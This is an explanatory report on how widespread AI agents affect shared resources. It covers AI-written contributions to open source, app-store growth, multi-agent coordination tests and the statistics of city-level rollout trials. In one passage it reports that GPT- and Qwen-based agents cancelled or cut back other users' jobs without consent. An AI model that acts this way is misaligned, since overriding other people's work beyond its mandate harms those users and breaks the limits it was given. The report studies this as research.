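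Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* that 294 popular projects received 6.8% more pull requests in 2025 than earlier trends predicted. For one-time contributors, the share of pull requests that maintainers merged was 18% lower than expected. The study had no comparison group, and AI-written changes may have been merged less often because they were worse. The lower share would be interference only if overloaded maintainers also turned away good changes from newcomers who hadn't used AI.

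One project's response clearly affected people who hadn't used AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that on 31 January 2026 the project would stop paying for reports of security flaws. He said this was an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". According to Afroz and colleagues, the share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, so maintainers had to read several times as many reports to find each real flaw.

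According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg had tried milder measures first. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts, and shaming them publicly helped only somewhat. Ending the payments removed the incentive for careless reports, but it also took the reward away from researchers who find real flaws without AI.

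Automating some code review may attract more submissions. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted an AI reviewer, people submitted about 8% more pull requests and maintainers reviewed about 10% more.

### More apps, but no more downloads

Demirer and colleagues also tracked new apps and browser extensions. Apple's store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled, from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google's Android store, a long decline in new apps ended and partly reversed.

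Total use of new apps did not grow with their number. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat for Apple and Android and kept falling for Chrome.

Competition for attention would explain this, but so would an increase in apps that nobody wants. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't distinguish these explanations. An app store could test them by showing more new apps to a random group of customers. If those customers chose different new apps but no more of them in total, the apps would be competing for limited attention. If they ignored the extra apps, poor quality would be the more likely explanation.

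More new apps may be finding a small audience, even though total use is flat. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and Demirer and colleagues use this to rule out the possibility that users are finding apps that suit them better. But the number of apps that reach ten ratings may still have risen, because more apps are being released. If 14% of the 100,000 apps from April 2026 reach ten ratings, that is 14,000 apps, compared with at most 10,500 a month before the surge.

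It may also be too early to judge. The effect of supervised agents on releases grew gradually over the 30 weeks, and the app data cover little more than a year of widespread agent use. New apps can take longer than three months to find users, although other time limits gave similar results.

Software that people build for their own use won't show up in these figures, however long we wait. A shop that uses an agent to write its own stock-control program may never publish a release or list an app. A company that sells software can also be missing from both counts. The company that He and colleagues studied keeps its code in private projects and provides its software as an online service, so its extra pull requests could have produced many new features without adding any releases or downloads to these figures.

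## Testing an agent before and during its rollout

App stores and software companies see these effects only after many people have adopted an agent. The agent's developer can look for them before release, by running many copies at once for users who all want the same limited thing. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, did this with five models in 77 scenarios. The users shared an overnight computing budget (25 scenarios), a clinic's calendar (24), a group order or booking (25), or a queue of code changes waiting for a software release (3). (Paliskara and Namchittai did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, where Lampinen works. Most of the results below are for Anthropic's models.)

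### One agent for everyone, or one each

The researchers compared four arrangements:

- one user who owns all the work and has one agent;
- several users who share one agent, the coordinator;
- several users with an agent each, where the agents can't message each other;
- several users with an agent each, where the agents can.

In one of the budget scenarios, four researchers have 92 jobs ready to run overnight. The jobs need 288 million tokens, the units in which language models produce text, but the budget is only 100 million. Nadia needs her results for an executive review on Monday, while Rosa says hers can wait until Friday. Every job starts automatically, so unless an agent cancels or shrinks some of them early, much of the budget can go to jobs that never finish. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the value of the best plan that fits the budget.

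| Arrangement (average of the budget scenarios) | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents with messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents without messages | 7% | 2% |

A single-user agent also did better than the messaging teams when it had as many jobs as eight or 16 users would have. It had the same kind of workload and budget as the teams, so the difficulty of the jobs doesn't explain the teams' poor results. A developer who tested only the single-user agent would have had no warning of the problem.

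Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, although the scenarios also differed between team sizes. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own raised scores by 13 to 57 percentage points, and some of these teams beat the coordinator. But the lead agents were told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

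A group of agents can score better while doing things users would object to. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times a night, while Opus 5 agents never did. Groups usually scored higher on nights when this happened than on other nights in the same scenario.

In the clinic, the score includes harm to bystanders. The calendar is full, so an agent has to move a routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient. The agent succeeds only if the urgent patient gets a slot in time and the displaced patient gets a new one. Separate Opus 5 agents that could message each other succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. The researchers then gave the separate agents three extra instructions: look for a routine appointment to move before putting off an urgent patient, act on information about a patient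 even if it comes from another caller, and make the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3%. With Sonnet 5, the same instructions raised success from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% for the coordinator.

The coordinator never got these instructions, so the results don't show whether separate agents would match an equally well-instructed coordinator. Much of the original shortfall may not have been a failure to coordinate, because Opus 5's agents often had all the facts they needed but booked the patient for a later day. The researchers also chose clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time, which tilts the comparison towards the coordinator.

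The group orders exposed a problem that can't arise with one agent. In each scenario, one user makes a request, such as having only a side dish so that the others can spend more. The agent that placed the order was sent this request in at least 94% of completed orders, but received it in time in only 47–67%. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, while rerunning them without this change fixed 46%.

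None of the four arrangements leaves users without AI or gives agents to only some of them. So the tests measure what people lose by having separate agents instead of a shared one, not the total effect of giving people agents.

### Planning a rollout test

Suppose a company has built an agent that books restaurant tables. It watches reservation pages around the clock and takes a cancelled table within seconds. In a small pilot, 70% of users get the table they want on a busy evening, compared with 50% of people without it. The company wants to know what would happen if everyone had the agent.

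Testing should start by identifying what users compete for, which for a restaurant-booking agent is tables at popular restaurants on busy evenings. The agent might fill tables that would otherwise have stayed empty after a late cancellation, which would benefit diners as a group. It might only take tables from people who would have phoned the next morning. Or it might leave more tables empty, if agents book three restaurants for each user and cancel two at the last minute. Users would have an advantage in the pilot in all three cases.

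The next choice is the unit to randomise.

| Unit | Main problem |
|---|---|
| User | Users and non-users compete for the same tables |
| Restaurant | People who can't get into one restaurant try another |
| Weekend (a switchback) | People book weeks ahead, so effects carry over |
| City | Some diners come from other cities |

Cities look like the best groups to randomise, because most people eat out near home. The company can then use two-stage randomisation, assigning each city a share of residents who will get the offer: 0%, 10%, 50% or 100%. The 10% cities reproduce the pilot and show how misleading its result would have been. The 50% cities have plenty of users and non-users to compare. Since many people will ignore the offer, as most did in the French job-counselling experiment, the company should make the offer the way it would at launch and record how many people use the agent.

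The company's records cover only its users, so it has to survey a random sample of residents in every city, including the 0% cities. The survey must count people who wanted a table but gave up. If discouraged diners stop trying, the success rate among those who still try can rise even though fewer people eat out. The company could check the survey results against restaurants' records of empty tables.

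Before the trial starts, the company should write down exactly how it will measure the total effect, because if it chooses a measure afterwards, it can pick the most flattering one. For example, among residents who want a table on a busy evening in the sixth month, the effect could be the percentage who get one in the 100% cities minus the percentage who get one in the 0% cities. Six months gives restaurants some time to respond, for instance by demanding deposits, so the company should also record what diners pay in deposits. It should decide in advance how large a loss to non-users would stop the launch.

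### How many cities the test needs

Suppose half of the people who want a table normally get one. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5 percentage points, at the usual 5% significance level. If everyone's outcome were independent, the standard formula, given in *Changing cluster composition in cluster randomised controlled trials*, would require

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 3,140 people,

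half of them in each group. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a 50% chance.

People in the same city aren't independent, because a food festival or a few restaurant closures affects all of them. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike outcomes are within a city. If the company surveys m people in each city, it has to multiply the sample by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

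This factor also widened the swings in demand when 10,000 agents chose between two servers. The numbers below are for ρ = 0.02.

| People surveyed per city | Design effect | Cities needed | People surveyed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.98 | 126 | 6,300 |
| 500 | 10.98 | 70 | 35,000 |
| 5,000 | 100.98 | 64 | 320,000 |

Surveying 5,000 people per city instead of 500 reduces the number of cities needed by only six. Even if the company surveyed everyone, it would need about 63 cities (3,140 × 0.02). These figures cover only the 0% and 100% groups, so a trial with four equal groups would need 140 cities at 500 people each.

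The number of cities needed depends heavily on ρ, which the company would have to estimate from past bookings. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 in its own field. Over that range, the total for the two groups goes from 38 cities to 320.

Differences in city size increase the design effect if the survey reaches more people in larger cities. The design effect then becomes 1 + ρ((cv² + 1)m − 1), where m is the average number surveyed per city and cv is the standard deviation of that number divided by its average. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol* uses this formula, by Kerry and Bland, for a stroke study. With a cv of 0.8, the number of cities needed rises from 70 to 110. Surveying 500 people in every city avoids this increase, but a small town then counts as much as a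 large city unless the analyst reweights the results, and reweighting loses some precision.

Data from before the trial can greatly reduce the number of cities needed. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that statisticians have worked out design effects for trials with baseline measurements. If cities' averages in the trial have a correlation of 0.8 with their averages a year earlier, adjusting for the earlier averages removes 64% of the variance, so the company needs 26 cities instead of 70.

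Measuring the direct effect takes far fewer cities. Users and non-users in the same 50% city experience the same festivals and closures, so the differences between cities drop out, and about seven cities would be enough to detect a gap of 5 points. Without the earlier data, the company would need 192 cities to detect a spillover of 3 points on non-users by comparing 50% cities with 0% cities.

The spillover calculation is also more sensitive to errors in ρ. In simulations reported in *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020), misjudging ρ could leave a trial with too little power to detect spillovers, while tests of the direct effect tended to have more power than they needed.

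### Problems peculiar to agents

People in the 0% cities may already use another company's booking agent. Suppose 30% of them do, and 90% of people in the 100% cities use one agent or another. The trial then compares 30% adoption with 90%, rather than 0% with 100%. If the new agent only replaced older ones, the trial would find no effect even if booking agents as a whole had made it harder to get a table. That result would be right about the company's own launch, but it would mislead a regulator who wanted to know how booking agents affect diners. The survey should therefore record which agent people use and, if possible, which model it runs on, since agents on the same model may all try for the same table.

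When markets cross city boundaries, a trial that compares cities can show a benefit that doesn't exist. Suppose the agent always gives its users a 20-point advantage over non-users but only moves tables between diners, so its total effect is zero. A fifth of the competition for tables comes from other cities, half of which have the agent. In a city where everyone has the agent, 90% of a diner's competitors have it too, and diners end up 2 points better off than if nobody had it. In a city without it, 10% of competitors have the agent, and diners end up 2 points worse off. The trial therefore shows a 4-point benefit. Merging neighbouring cities into larger regions would reduce this error but leave fewer units to compare.

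Some shared resources are national. If one website handles reservations for every city, agents that all check it the moment new tables appear could slow it down everywhere. As with a national price list, comparing cities would not show the effect, so the company should also track the website's speed as the number of agents grows.

The agent may change during six months of testing, and results for one version may not hold for the next, as happened with the two GPT models in the road game. The company could freeze the model, but might then learn about an agent it no longer sells. If it updates every city at once, the result averages two versions and may not be accurate for either. It could instead randomise the order in which cities get the update to compare the versions, though with fewer cities for each. Updates to rival agents are less of a problem when they reach all cities together, because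 they affect both sides of the comparison.

### When accounts may be human or AI

A booking platform may not know which accounts belong to diners and which belong to bots that resell reservations. An average over all accounts could hide the effect on people. In March 2026, Overman and colleagues proposed a way to estimate that effect without identifying people one by one.

The method needs a classifier that gives each account a probability of being human. The classifier can be wrong about individual accounts as long as its probabilities are right on average in large groups. Suppose a change raises people's activity by 0.5 and lowers bots' activity by 0.4. In a group that is 80% human, the average effect is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.4 = +0.32. In a group that is 20% human, it is −0.22. The average effect rises by 0.54 as the human share rises by 60 percentage points. Extending this linear trend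 to a group that is 100% human gives +0.5, the true effect on people.

Estimating spillovers takes more work because accounts also react to each other. The researchers sort accounts into groups that differ in how many are probably human and in how often they got the treatment. They then fit an equation in which a group's average outcome depends on its own mix of accounts and how often they were treated, the share treated in the whole population, and the population's average outcome one period earlier. They use this equation to project what would happen to people if every account got the treatment and if none did.

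Overman and colleagues tested this on a simulated dating site with 100 people and 100 bots, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The treatment was a post about a couple who had met through the site. Each user could respond to up to four posts a round. When everyone saw the success story, people responded to 0.505 more posts and bots to 0.418 fewer, so the average over all accounts rose by only 0.043. They report that the usual estimators gave results near zero and missed the effect on people. The new method's average error was 0.037 with a classifier that mislabelled about 2% of accounts.

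The method assumes random treatment, a large population, and a treated share that varies over time. It also assumes that an account's type never changes. A trial that hands out booking agents breaks this assumption, because software starts to operate accounts that people used to run themselves. The platform would have to classify each account by its owner, diner or reseller, rather than by who or what operates it.

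The researchers' general model lets spillovers differ between people and bots, but the equation they fit gives every group the same spillover. If other users' agents hurt diners more than they hurt resellers, the estimate for diners could be wrong. The simulation was also a favourable case, because the prompts made the simulated people optimistic and the bots cynical.

### What simulation can replace

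Simulation is a good way to find failures early. A developer can give agents to every simulated diner without affecting real ones, and can try a fix such as the block on checkout within days. One pass through 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios, with every arrangement, takes about 5.4 billion tokens, and about 370 hours if the runs go one after another. That is still much easier than a six-month trial in 140 cities.

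Simulation can also reveal effects that depend on when an agent is introduced. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) had ten simulated users choose among AI systems to answer factual questions, and return more often to systems that had answered correctly. When the model Qwen3 was available from the start, users sent it 58% of their questions in the second half of the simulation. When it joined halfway through, they sent it 36%, although the same seven systems were competing. Its benchmark score was the same in both cases. With so few users, chance may explain part of the difference.

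A simulation can't supply the facts about people and businesses that determine the size of an effect. The booking company needs to know how many tables stay empty now, how many people would accept the agent, and how soon restaurants would demand deposits. Language models playing diners and restaurants will produce answers to all three questions, but the answers may be wrong. In the road game, a warning led agents to jam one of the roads, while people given the same warning kept both moving.

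The test software can itself cause failures. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) warns that rules for taking turns may work with a few agents and break down with many, which makes it hard to tell what caused a result. In the clinic, the software retired any agent that sent five empty replies in a row, and with the model GPT-5.6-terra, 75 calls to retired agents went unanswered. The callers included at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got a booking in time. A developer who looked only at the scores might have blamed poor coordination.

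Simulation is most useful for deciding what a field trial should measure and for checking each new version of the model. If an update changes how simulated agents compete for tables, the earlier field results need to be rechecked. An unchanged simulation is some evidence that those results still hold, but restaurants and diners could still behave differently.

### From 10% adoption to 100%

Companies usually release a feature in steps. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) gives the example of a five-day schedule in which 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and then 20% of users get the feature. Drawing a line through the early results and extending it to 100% may give a wrong estimate of the effect of a full release. The table shows three ways the booking agent could change the percentage of people who get a reservation.

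| Share with the agent | New tables keep turning up | Empty tables run out | Agents start hoarding tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 10% | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 20% | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 50% | +5 | +2 | −2.5 |
| 100% | +10 | +2 | −10 |

In the first case, every additional agent finds tables that would have stayed empty. In the second, agents fill all such tables by the time 20% of people have an agent. In the third, once more than 20% of people have agents, competition leads the agents to hold spare bookings, which leaves more tables empty. The three cases are identical up to 20%, so no amount of data from the early steps could distinguish them. Predicting the effect at 100% from results at 10% therefore requires an assumption about how the market works.

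Cortez and colleagues make such an assumption explicit. They suppose that a person's outcome depends on the separate effects of groups of at most β treated people. At share s, the chance that two particular people are both treated is about s², and for three people it is about s³. The average outcome is then a polynomial in s of degree β, so measurements at β + 1 different shares determine the whole curve. For example, β might be 5 for a feature that lets up to five people meet in an online room. The researchers note that a low β generally rules out thresholds and saturation, which the second and third cases in the table involve.

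Even if the assumption is right, the forecast can be useless. Suppose β is 2 and the company measures the average change, A, at 5% and 10%. The curve through these points gives

change at 100% = 190 × A(10%) − 360 × A(5%).

With A(10%) = 1 and A(5%) = 0.5, the forecast is +10. If noise raises the 5% measurement to 0.55, the forecast becomes −8. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2024) shows that extrapolating from a maximum share p multiplies the variance by about (β/p)^(2β). Here β = 2 and p = 0.1, so the variance grows by a factor of about 20⁴, or 160,000, and a typical error grows about 400-fold.

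One proposal is for the company to pick a fifth of the cities and raise the share of people with the agent there in steps to 50%, instead of giving it to 10% of people everywhere. The same number of people get the agent, but a typical error grows about 16-fold, although each measurement also rests on fewer people. The drawback is that the results are biased when people in the chosen cities compete with people elsewhere.

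In the extreme case, the company gives the agent to everyone in a tenth of the cities. It still treats only 10% of the country, but it can see what full adoption does to a city. If each city is a separate market, the company doesn't have to extrapolate from low adoption.

A test in only some cities would still miss responses that depend on national adoption. A restaurant chain might ignore agents in a tenth of its cities, then require deposits at every branch once agents are everywhere. To forecast that, the company launching the agent needs to model how chains set their booking rules, or at least have a few conversations with them before the launch.
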